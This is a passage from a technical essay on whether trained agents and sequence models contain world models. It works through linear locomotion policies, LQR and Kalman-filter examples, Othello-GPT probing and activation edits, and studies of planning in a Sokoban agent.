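The simulator defined the inputs before training began, so these linear policies could have failed. Their success is a discovery mainly about the tasks, because it shows that a linear function of each robot's joint angles and velocities can move it well.

The finding also covers only a narrow range of situations. In the standard tasks, the robot starts upright and close to its normal gait, and the episode usually ends if it falls. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that small pushes made the trained walker fall and it couldn't get up, and that the swimmer couldn't turn if its heading changed. Almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough region, so a linear policy can more easily control a robot that rarely leaves its usual cycle of movements.

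They then made the tasks harder, for instance by starting some episodes with the walker lying on the ground. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but it moved less efficiently than a neural network policy. A policy with 500 random features did best. Each feature was the sine of a random linear combination of the measurements, and training fitted only the linear map from features to torques. This policy is linear in the features but not in the angles and velocities, so its success supports a weaker claim than the linear policy's success does.

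*Code to Control* (2026) falls between policies linear in raw measurements and policies linear in a hidden layer. A language model writes a program that computes features from the robot's state, and a search then fits a matrix that maps those features to actions. People can read the program to see what each feature means, which they can't do with a hidden layer. But the language model chose the features to suit the task, so a policy linear in them is less surprising than one linear in the raw measurements.

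Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed the robot's state from the policy's input. Each joint's target angle followed a sine wave, with one frequency for the swing of a leg and another for its time on the ground. This policy had about a dozen adjustable numbers and did respectably on all the tasks above except Humanoid, which they didn't try. It compared well with linear policies found by random search and did about as well as PPO, a standard method for training networks, though SAC did better. The robots still had some feedback, because a simple low-level controller compared each joint's actual angle with its target. Even so, a robot's ability to run is weak evidence that its policy contains an internal model of the robot, since sine waves can also make it run.

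### The same policy for two different worlds

The linear walking policy consists of $W$ and $b$. Its only "latent state" is its input, so a probe for a joint angle would recover the angle the simulator had just supplied. The policy has no memory and does not compute the next state.

One might still suspect that the dynamics are hidden in $W$, since training shaped $W$ through trial and error in one particular world. A problem small enough to solve by hand shows why they need not be. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, recommends the linear quadratic regulator as the simplest non-trivial test of control methods. In one dimension, a cart is at distance $x$ from its target, the controller pushes with force $u$, and the next position is

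$$x' = ax + bu.$$

Each step costs $x^2 + u^2$, so both distance and effort are expensive, and the controller minimises the total cost over an unlimited future.

Doubling the starting distance doubles every later position and every push under the best plan, which quadruples the cost. The lowest possible total cost from $x$ is therefore $px^2$ for some number $p$. It must equal the cost of the current step plus the lowest cost from the next position:

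$$px^2 = \min_u \left[x^2 + u^2 + p(ax+bu)^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u + pb(ax+bu) = 0$, so the best action is linear in the position:

$$u = -kx, \qquad k = \frac{abp}{1+b^2p}.$$

The number $k$ is the gain. Putting this action back into the equation for the cost gives the Riccati equation,

$$p = 1 + \frac{a^2p}{1+b^2p},$$

whose positive solution is the right one.

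If $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the Riccati equation becomes $p^2 - p - 1 = 0$, so $p = 1.618$ and the gain is $k = 1.618/2.618 = 0.618$. If $a = 1.4495$ and $b = 2$, it becomes $4p^2 - 5.101p - 1 = 0$, so $p = 1.448$ and $k$ is again 0.618.

In the first world, a cart that nobody pushes stays where it is. In the second, its distance from the target grows by 45% per step, and the same push moves it twice as far. Yet the optimal policy in both is $u = -0.618x$. Any positive $a$ and $b$ with $a^2 + ab - b^2 = 1$ give this gain (2 and 3, for example), so infinitely many worlds share the policy. Random disturbances wouldn't tell the worlds apart either, since, as Recht notes, they raise the cost without changing the best action.

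So a policy can be linear in the true state of the world, and optimal, without determining how the world works. This is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which recovers transitions from an agent that is competent at many goals, because the cart's controller has only one. If the penalty on pushing doubles, so that each step's penalty is $x^2 + 2u^2$, the best gain is 0.500 in the first world and 0.569 in the second, and the policies then distinguish the worlds. Under the original penalty, a value function would also help, as in the work of Letcher and colleagues, because $p$ differs between the worlds even though $k$ doesn't.

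We also can't tell from the gain how it was found. An engineer can estimate $a$ and $b$ from data and solve the Riccati equation, or search for $k$ by trial and error. Mania and colleagues compared these approaches on a three-dimensional version of the problem, where both produce a controller that is a single matrix. Random search came close to the optimal controller without estimating the dynamics, but estimating them first took far less data.

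### A noisy sensor and the Kalman filter

So far the controller has been told the exact position. Now suppose that random disturbances $w_t$ move the cart and that the controller sees only a noisy reading $y_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = cx_t + v_t.$$

The disturbances and the sensor noise $v_t$ are Gaussian, with variances $q$ and $r$. The best estimate $\hat x_t$ of the position is the position's average value given all past readings and actions. The world's probability distribution defines $\hat x_t$ whether or not a network computes it.

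The Kalman filter computes it in two steps. It first predicts where the cart should now be, and then corrects the prediction using the new reading:

$$\bar x_{t+1} = a\hat x_t + bu_t,$$

$$\hat x_{t+1} = \bar x_{t+1} + L\,(y_{t+1} - c\,\bar x_{t+1}).$$

The factor $L$ sets how much to trust the sensor. Once the filter has run for a while, it settles at

$$L = \frac{cm}{c^2m + r}, \qquad m = q + \frac{a^2 r m}{c^2m + r},$$

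where $m$ is the variance of the prediction's error. A noisier sensor makes $L$ smaller, and a less predictable cart makes it larger. The equation for $m$ has the same form as the Riccati equation, with the sensor's $c$ in the place of $b$.

The best action is now $u_t = -k\hat x_t$, with the same $k$ as before, so the controller uses the estimate in place of the true state. For linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost, one can design the estimator and the controller separately and then connect them, which Zhu calls the separation principle.

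The policy is therefore linear in a latent state with a definition of its own. A network whose memory holds $\hat x_t$ would have learned something substantial, but the linear readout would still be only the number $-0.618$. The world's dynamics appear in the memory's update, which combines the filter's two steps:

$$\hat x_{t+1} = (1-Lc)\,a\,\hat x_t + (1-Lc)\,b\,u_t + L\,y_{t+1}.$$

The table sets $c$ and both variances to 1.

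| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 and 1 | 1.4495 and 2 |
| Readout from memory to action | $-0.618$ | $-0.618$ |
| Weight on the old estimate | 0.382 | 0.414 |
| Weight on the last action | 0.382 | 0.571 |
| Weight on the new reading | 0.618 | 0.714 |

The readouts are identical, but the updates differ. With $c = 1$, dividing the weights on the old estimate and the last action by one minus the weight on the new reading recovers $a$ and $b$. In the second world, this gives $a \approx 0.414/0.286 \approx 1.45$ and $b \approx 0.571/0.286 \approx 2$. An untrained memory like those in the CarRacing experiments also mixes old and new readings, but its weights are unrelated to $a$ and $b$.

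Covering the sensor is a more practical test. Suppose the estimate is 2 and the controller pushes with $-1.236$. Without a new reading, a correct memory should update the estimate to 0.764 in the first world and 0.427 in the second.

A real network probably wouldn't store the estimate directly. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) analyses recurrent policies for this kind of problem and interprets the hidden state as the estimate multiplied by the Riccati solution, which for the cart is $p\hat x$. In the first world, the memory would hold $1.618\hat x$ and the readout would be $-0.382$, which gives the same actions. The memory's update would then mix the dynamics, the sensor correction and the effect of the controller's own actions. A network therefore needn't have separate parts for estimation and control, even though the mathematics separates them.

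The argument weakens outside the linear-Gaussian case. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) points out that acting on a single best estimate is generally suboptimal in nonlinear systems. An agent also doesn't strictly need to compute such an estimate, since its history of observations and actions contains the same information. Whether trained agents do anything like Kalman filtering is therefore an empirical question.

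### Prediction and correction in a navigation robot

In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (2025), Janny, Poirier and colleagues looked for prediction and correction in a wheeled robot that drives to a given point in a building. The agent has a recurrent memory $h_t$, and a policy linear in $h_t$ chooses among 28 combinations of forward and turning speed. The agent's inputs include camera images, distance measurements, the previous action and odometry, which estimates the robot's position and velocity from the rotation of its wheels.

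The agent learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator that copied the real robot's delays and inertia. In a real building it reached 92.5% of its goals. A version trained with instant changes of speed reached 10%.

If the agent predicts its own motion and then corrects the prediction, errors in either step should hurt its performance. Janny and colleagues altered the simulated robot's response time, damping or top speed, or added noise to its odometry. Because these changes have different units, the researchers measured each one by how far it shifted the robot's path when the robot repeated the same five-second action sequences. For a given shift, noisy odometry hurt performance the most, but changes to the response time and damping hurt it almost as much. The agent seems to depend both on its sensors and on the robot moving as it did in training.

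One would expect that from a Kalman-like agent, but also from a simpler one. A policy with no internal prediction can be tuned to a particular response time, just as the cart's gain of 0.618 suits only some worlds. If the response time changes, the policy will brake too late.

The probes give more direct evidence. Janny and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the robot's future position from $h_t$ alone, up to 20 steps (about six seconds) ahead. The robot can travel at one metre per second, and the average error in unseen buildings was 0.77 metres. The error fell to 0.44 metres when the probe also received the goal and the action just before the predicted moment.

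Several details weaken this evidence a little. The odometry already includes the current velocity, so a linear probe can extrapolate the robot's path without a learned model. The comparison also lacks an untrained memory as a control. Training included a second linear head that had to output the goal's position relative to the robot, which directly encouraged the network to make that variable linearly readable. Finally, the probe that received a later action had information about the robot's future behaviour.

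Janny and colleagues also ran a version of the covered-sensor test. They let the agent's own memory update run forward without new observations, then used a trained probe to read positions from the resulting memory. Of all their experiments, this one bears most directly on a world model's transition rule, because it tests how the memory changes. The average error was 0.56 metres, and they call the results lukewarm. They conclude that their sensitivity method "suggests" a Kalman-like procedure, which seems about right.

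### Linear memories that track a hidden position

The Kalman filter's update is linear because the cart's dynamics are linear. For an agent that moves among a finite number of places, the best estimate is a probability for each place, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities nonlinearly. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that a linear memory can still sometimes be enough.

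Storing logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Suppose a robot is in one of three rooms arranged in a ring, and its memory holds the scores $(2, 0, 0)$. Applying a softmax gives a probability of 79% for room 1. The robot moves one room clockwise, which always works, so the scores shift to $(0, 2, 0)$. It then hears a beep, which has a probability of 90% in room 2 and 10% in the others. Bayes' rule multiplies each room's probability by the probability of a beep there, so the robot adds the logarithm of the beep's probability to each score. The scores are now $(-2.3, 1.9, -2.3)$, which gives a probability of 97% for room 2.

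In general, the update is

$$w_t = P(a_{t-1})\,w_{t-1} + \log(E^\top y_t),$$

where $w_t$ holds the scores. The matrix $P(a)$ rearranges them in the way that action $a$ moves the robot, and the last term holds the log-probability of the new observation in each place. The memory's update therefore contains both halves of the environment's rules, the effects of actions in $P$ and the behaviour of the sensor in $E$.

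This is exact only if actions have certain outcomes and no two places lead to the same one. If the robot sometimes slips, several rooms contribute to the probability of the next room, and the logarithm of a sum is not a linear function of the separate logarithms. For small slip probabilities $\varepsilon$, Zhao and colleagues use an approximation that gradually forgets old evidence:

$$w_t = (1-\delta)\,P(a_{t-1})\,w_{t-1} + \delta\log(E^\top y_t).$$

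With a suitable $\delta$, the long-run probability of picking the wrong place shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same rate as for the best possible nonlinear filter.

They tried this in a small game with 12 positions on a ring. The agent moves one or two steps in either direction, with a 5% chance of overshooting and a 5% chance of slipping, and observes only which of four beacons seems strongest. They built the approximate filter from the game's true rules and trained a policy on top of it, and the policy quickly reached a high score. An ordinary linear recurrent memory, trained from scratch together with its policy, scored lower, even though it had 256 units and the filter had 12.

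The theorem shows that a linear memory can hold a world model of this kind, with the transition rule in its update matrices. We can't tell from the theorem or the game scores whether training produces one.

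## Othello-GPT: the same network passes or fails depending on the variable chosen

For the walking robots, the simulator supplied the variables, so nobody had to decide how to describe a joint angle. On an Othello board, researchers can label a disc by its colour or by whether it belongs to the player about to move. Labelling by colour led researchers to conclude that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was nonlinear, but labelling relative to the player about to move showed that it was linear.

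### A network that learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can flip discs several squares away, so the colour of a disc depends on much of the game so far.

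In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received only the list of squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict the next one. It has eight layers with 512 activations per move, and a linear head turns the final vector into 60 logits, one for each square that a player can choose.

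Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that begin with it. That network's error rate was 0.02%.

The head is linear in both the trained and the untrained network. With 60 logits, it reads at most 59 of the 512 directions in the last layer. The other 453 or more could encode the complete board or no information about it.

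### Two labellings of the same board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one, while probes with one hidden layer were almost always right. They concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with the same weights but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes worked almost perfectly. The first two rows of the table come from the 2022 experiments and the last two from the 2023 ones. Each row shows the result for the best layer.

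| Labels | Probe | Error, untrained network | Error, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Black, white, empty | One hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Black, white, empty | Linear | Not reported | 25.0% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 63.0% | 0.4% |

The 63% error in the last row is a poor control. Always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game gives an error of only 38%, so the probe on the untrained network probably fitted badly. A later study provides a better comparison.

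### Why colour is not linear here

For an occupied square, let $m$ be $1$ if the disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours. Let $t$ be $1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. Let $c$ be $1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one. Then

$$c = m\,t.$$

Suppose a layer encodes $m$ along one direction and $t$ along another. A linear probe for colour computes $\alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$ and answers "black" if the result is positive. It has to satisfy four conditions:

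| Disc | To move | Colour | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | Black | $\alpha + \beta + \gamma > 0$ |
| Yours | White | Black | $-\alpha - \beta + \gamma > 0$ |
| Mine | White | White | $\alpha - \beta + \gamma < 0$ |
| Yours | Black | White | $-\alpha + \beta + \gamma < 0$ |

Adding the first two conditions gives $\gamma > 0$, and adding the last two gives $\gamma < 0$, so no choice of weights satisfies all four. If the four cases are equally common, the best linear prediction of $c$ explains none of its variance.

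The measured error rates fit this account. Averaged over a game, about 53% of the squares are occupied. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong about 26.5% of the time, which is almost exactly the linear probe's error on the untrained network. On the trained network, the linear colour probes did only slightly better.

A probe with one hidden layer can do the multiplication itself, because

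$$m\,t = |m+t| - 1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(m+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-t) - 1.$$

Two hidden units per square are enough for a probe to compute colour from ownership and the turn. So the success of the nonlinear colour probe didn't show that the network represents colour nonlinearly. The network may represent ownership and the turn linearly, with the probe combining them. Lee and Kondor rank simple probes by polynomial degree, with linear probes as degree one. In this layer, ownership has degree one and colour has degree two.

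Which variable a linear probe can recover depends on how the network encodes the board. Since $m = c\,t$ also holds, a network that encoded colour and the turn linearly would give the opposite results. Ownership suits Othello-GPT's task because swapping all the colours and the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged. But the logits were $Wh + b$ in all these experiments, so nobody could have predicted from the form of the head which probe would succeed.

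### Editing the board inside the network

Both groups also tested whether the network uses the board that the probes find. Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose one square in a position and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because changing one layer alone leaves the old board available elsewhere in the network.

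If the altered board has $N$ legal moves, the network's $N$ top-ranked moves should be exactly those. The score counts the illegal moves among the network's top $N$ plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without an edit and 0.12 with one. Each illegal move displaces a legal one and counts as two errors, so the edited network listed about one illegal move in every 17 positions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edit cut the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

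Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simple addition. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) repeated these edits in transformers trained on more than one version of the rules. Directions from a probe for one version steered the predictions for another almost as well as directions from that version's own probe, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the probe has found the single correct direction for a variable.

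The board also doesn't explain all of the network's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, there were positions where the correct legal moves could be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. These positions became more common towards the end, perhaps because a simpler rule is often enough when few squares are left. But edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network seems to combine several methods.

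### What a probe result needs before it counts

A linear probe can fit its training data perfectly even if the labels are meaningless. Take $N$ training positions with hidden vectors of $d$ numbers each, where $N \le d$, and stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix $H$. Suppose they are in general position, which here means that no row is a linear combination of the others. Then $HH^\top$ is invertible. For any list of labels $y$, choose the weights

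$$w = H^\top (HH^\top)^{-1} y.$$

The probe's outputs on the training positions are $Hw = HH^\top(HH^\top)^{-1}y = y$, so it reproduces every label. Adding a constant term is equivalent to adding one dimension, which lets the probe fit one more position. With 512 activations, a linear probe can therefore fit any labelling of 513 positions whose activation vectors are in general position. It could even fit labels chosen by coin toss, though it would then do no better than chance on new positions.

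The accuracy to report is therefore the probe's accuracy on held-out states. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 separate games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues held out a random fifth of their individual examples. This is a slightly weaker test, because a position in the test set can be one move away from a position in the training set.

A probe that has memorised its training items can still score well on held-out data if the same items recur there. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict parts of speech from the representations of the language model ELMo. As a control, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy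 on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

The same could happen in Othello, which has only 60 different moves. If each move had a random label, then by the argument above, a linear probe on the network's input vectors could almost certainly learn all 60 labels and would then predict them correctly in every new game.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) criticises control tasks because they always give a word the same random tag. This rewards pure memorisation in a way that real language doesn't, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random labels drops sharply when the language model is untrained, so the control partly measures the representation and not just the probe.

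A probe's score on a trained network can also be compared with its score on an untrained network or on the raw input, and the two comparisons can disagree. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed learned simulators of the Atari game Breakout. A linear probe explained 99.9% of the variance in the paddle's position, while the same probe on an untrained model did worse than guessing the average. But a linear probe on the raw pixels also explained 99.9%, so the result is not strong evidence of learning. The ball's horizontal position passed both tests, with the probe explaining 85% of the variance in one simulator, while a probe on the pixels did worse than guessing the average.

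In their 2025 paper on defining world models, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result. They add a matching condition for the output, which matters for policies because if a simple function of the action scores already gives the variable, finding it in a hidden layer is unsurprising.

In October 2026, Garg applied the input comparison to Othello-GPT in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg trained a classifier on a summary of the moves that included whether anyone had played on a square, which player did and how long ago, but did not work out any flips. A probe's accuracy is evidence that the network keeps track of flips only if it is higher than this classifier's.

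| Labels | Floor without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74% | 89% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 81% | 99% | 98% |

The linear colour probe does worse than a method that ignores flips. The linear ownership probe closes 92% of the gap between its floor and a perfect score. The nonlinear colour probe closes only 45%, but Garg trained it on far fewer positions than the original study did. The floor would also rise if the summary allowed rough guesses about flips, but the 18-point margin is large enough for the ownership result to hold even if the floor rose substantially.

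### Choosing the variable after the first probe fails

Nanda and colleagues knew that linear probes for colour had failed when they tried ownership. The objection is that such a search brings back the triviality that independent variables were meant to exclude, because anyone free to keep changing the variable will eventually find one on which a linear probe succeeds.

The objection is right in the extreme case. If a variable is defined as 1 whenever $w \cdot h > 0$, where $h$ is the hidden layer's activation vector and $w$ is any direction in that layer, a linear probe for it is always perfect, even on held-out games and in an untrained network. But finding this variable's value for a new position requires running the network. Whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" can be worked out from a record of the game, because it is defined by the board and whose turn it is. Since that definition doesn't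 depend on the network, a probe for ownership could have failed, as the probe for colour did.

This reply is weaker for a complicated variable. A researcher could fit a long formula about the board to the activations and then present it as an independent definition, so researchers should name their variables before the search or report how many they tried. Garg likewise recommends choosing the comparison before seeing any scores. In the published account, the search covered two closely related labellings, and choosing between two can't raise accuracy on new games from 81% to 99% by luck.

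The cleanest test is to probe a new network, because the variable is then fixed in advance. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes later experiments that found a linear representation of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The interventions are also evidence, since the ownership labels predicted how the moves would change.

Nanda and colleagues admit that what counts as a natural variable may depend on the observer. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. The network represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly and distance itself nonlinearly. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who claims that a network's representation is linear has to specify the variable.

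### How much of the game the network has learned

A world model in the sense used here also needs a rule for how the board changes. Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation of the discs flipped by the latest move, and editing it changed the predicted moves. That representation describes the difference between one board and the next. But the network has only eight layers, so it can't build each board from the previous one through a game of up to 60 moves. It must compute the board from the list of moves in some other way, so these results don't establish a transition rule from one latent state to the next.

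In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) argue that decoding the board alone reveals little about whether a network has captured the rules. They fed Othello-GPT illegal moves and trained linear probes to detect them. The probes could also distinguish between moves to an occupied square, moves that trap no discs and moves that only the opponent could have made. They leave open whether the network uses this information. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game to about 7% near the end, even though its top-ranked move is almost always legal.

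Other tests suggest that the board representation has a narrow use. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned Othello models on small new tasks and checked whether they generalised according to the board. They mostly did not, although the models' moves were nearly always legal. This counts against calling the board a general-purpose model of the game, but it doesn't contradict the interventions, which concern move prediction.

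In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that linear maps could closely align their final hidden layers. They consider this much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than probing. It seems weaker than probing as evidence about the board, because networks with linear heads and similar move scores will be alike in the directions those heads use, whether or not the networks represent a board.

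Like a policy, Othello-GPT outputs a score for every move, but nobody trained it to win. Its training games were random, so the ideal output gives every legal move the same probability. To produce that output, the network has to tell legal from illegal moves everywhere on the board, whereas an agent trained by reward only has to find one good action. A linear board representation in Othello-GPT therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward-trained agent has one, and the agent has to be tested with its own probes and interventions.

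## A Sokoban agent: testing whether the policy uses what a probe finds

Researchers have studied in unusual detail one agent trained with rewards to play the puzzle game Sokoban. They probed it for its future moves, edited what the probes found, and checked whether its behaviour changed as predicted.

### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

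Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 900,000 levels of 8 by 8 squares. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and lost 1 point for each box pushed off a target and 0.01 per step. It was never trained to predict the next board. After 250 million steps, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

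The network follows a 2019 design by Guez and colleagues. Its three recurrent layers keep the shape of the grid, and each stores 32 numbers per square. The three layers run three times before every move, and each run is called a tick. After the last tick, another layer with a ReLU produces a vector $h$, and the usual linear head turns $h$ into five logits, one for each direction and one for staying put. Bush and colleagues probed and edited the recurrent layers, which come before $h$.

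### Probing for moves that haven't happened yet

The agent sees the whole board, so finding the boxes' current positions in its activations might show only that the network copies its input. Bush and colleagues asked about the future instead. They defined two variables for every square:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, from which direction it will come next time.
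- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square again and, if so, in which direction the next push will go.

Each variable has five possible values: the four directions and "never". Both variables depend on the agent's behaviour, but anyone can work them out by watching the rest of the episode, without looking at the activations.

Sokoban has no randomness, and the trained agent always takes the action with the highest logit, so the board and the agent's memory together determine everything that follows. The probes can show whether the network has already computed this future and stored it in a simple form.

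The smallest probe is a linear classifier with 160 parameters that takes the 32 numbers for one square of one layer. A larger one also takes the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same probes on the board itself. They measured F1 because accuracy would be misleading when "never" is the right answer for most squares. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. The table shows the average F1 score over the four directions, and a perfect score is 1.

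| Variable | Squares seen by the probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach | 1 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Agent approach | 9 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Box push | 1 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Box push | 9 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

The baseline gains much more from the extra squares than the probes on the network do, which suggests that the network stores information about each square's future mostly at that square. However, a linear probe on the raw contents of a few squares is a fairly weak baseline, because it can't trace a route across the board. Bush and colleagues also probed copies of the agent saved early in training, and the probes' scores rose over the first 50 million steps. This is some evidence that training produced the representation, although the labels also changed with the agent's behaviour.

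As with Othello-GPT, the choice of variable mattered. The agent seems to store its plan as a set of arrows on the grid rather than as a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". To test for a list, Bush and colleagues probed for the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes received a whole layer as input and had 64 times as many parameters, but they beat their baseline only slightly.

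### Plans that improve with extra computation

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, and the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, an early plan sent two boxes to the same target, and a later plan redirected one of the boxes.

If the arrows are part of a computation that is still running, more time should make them more accurate. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks per episode. The decoded arrows became better predictions of what the agent later did.

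They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks the entrance to a corridor with another box and target at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no pause when the corridor was 2 squares long, a two-step pause at 10 squares, and a three-step pause at 14. This is what one would expect if the agent has to build a route backward from the far end before the route can affect the first push.

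### Editing the plan

All of this is compatible with arrows that merely accompany the agent's decisions. To test whether the policy uses them, Bush and colleagues edited them. If $g_{x,y}$ is the list of 32 numbers for a square and $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for value $k$, the edit is

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers designed 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it can push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to squares along the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. The controls used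 random vectors of similar length.

| Edited layer | Long walk: probe vectors | Long walk: random vectors | Long push: probe vectors | Long push: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random vectors are a necessary control because they worked about 30% of the time in most conditions. Presumably, disturbing the squares along the short way can be enough to make the agent avoid it. The random vectors' success also varied greatly between draws. The probe vectors still did much better, though the margin was smallest for pushes in layer 1.

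Another experiment used 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without a pause. The researchers added an arrow for the agent's own path, showing it stepping onto the target at the corridor's entrance. The arrow encodes nothing about the box beside the entrance, but the agent has to keep the entrance clear to walk through it, so the edit should make it push the box somewhere else. At layer 2, the edit often did this, and the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed.

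### Harder levels and a more precise edit

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network of the same design at about the same time. They adapted their probes in part from those of Bush and colleagues, and the two teams shared a member. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network for 2 billion steps and tested it on standard levels from the hardest set instead of hand-made ones. Their probes received the activations of all three layers at a square.

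They also edited differently. Adding $w_k$ raises the probe's score for that value by the same amount whatever the score was before. Taufeeque and colleagues instead made the smallest change that brings the score up to a chosen level $\alpha$. For activations $z$ and probe weights $p$, the edited activations are

$$z' = z + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot z).$$

If the score is already high enough, nothing changes. For the direction probes, they also set the scores of the competing values to zero.

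They counted an edit as successful if it changed the agent's action in the intended way, which is a more immediate test than whether the agent completes a detour. The "average" column gives the success rate over about 24,000 cases. For the "best case" column, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked.

| Variable | Probe F1 | Edit succeeds, average | Edit succeeds, best case |
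|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it fills next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent often resisted edits that would have pushed a box into an unrecoverable position, and it usually returned to a better plan when the edits stopped. This plausibly explains the gap between 49% and 82% for box directions.

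Both studies found that the network stores future box movements in a form that a linear probe can read, that these plans improve with more computation, and that editing them changes the agent's behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles early in a level, apparently because it has learned to give itself more time to plan. Most of these circles disappear if it is first made to wait for six steps.

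Edits to the agent's own path succeeded more than 90% of the time in Bush and colleagues' study but only 7% of the time in the 2024 study. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a 2025 follow-up to the 2024 study by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, suggests that this is because the planned path affects the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The 2024 tests, on hard levels, did not separate steps with a push from steps without one. In Bush and colleagues' hand-made walking levels, the agent chose between paths before any push. Bush and colleagues also edited a whole series of squares at every step, which leaves less of the old plan in place.

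### Why the layer matters

None of these experiments edited $h$, the layer in which the policy is linear by construction. An edit there would have succeeded much more often, but its success would not have been evidence for a plan or a world model.

Suppose an agent prefers "up" and we want it to prefer "right". Let $w_{\text{right}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ be the head's rows for the two actions, and add a multiple of their difference to the last hidden layer:

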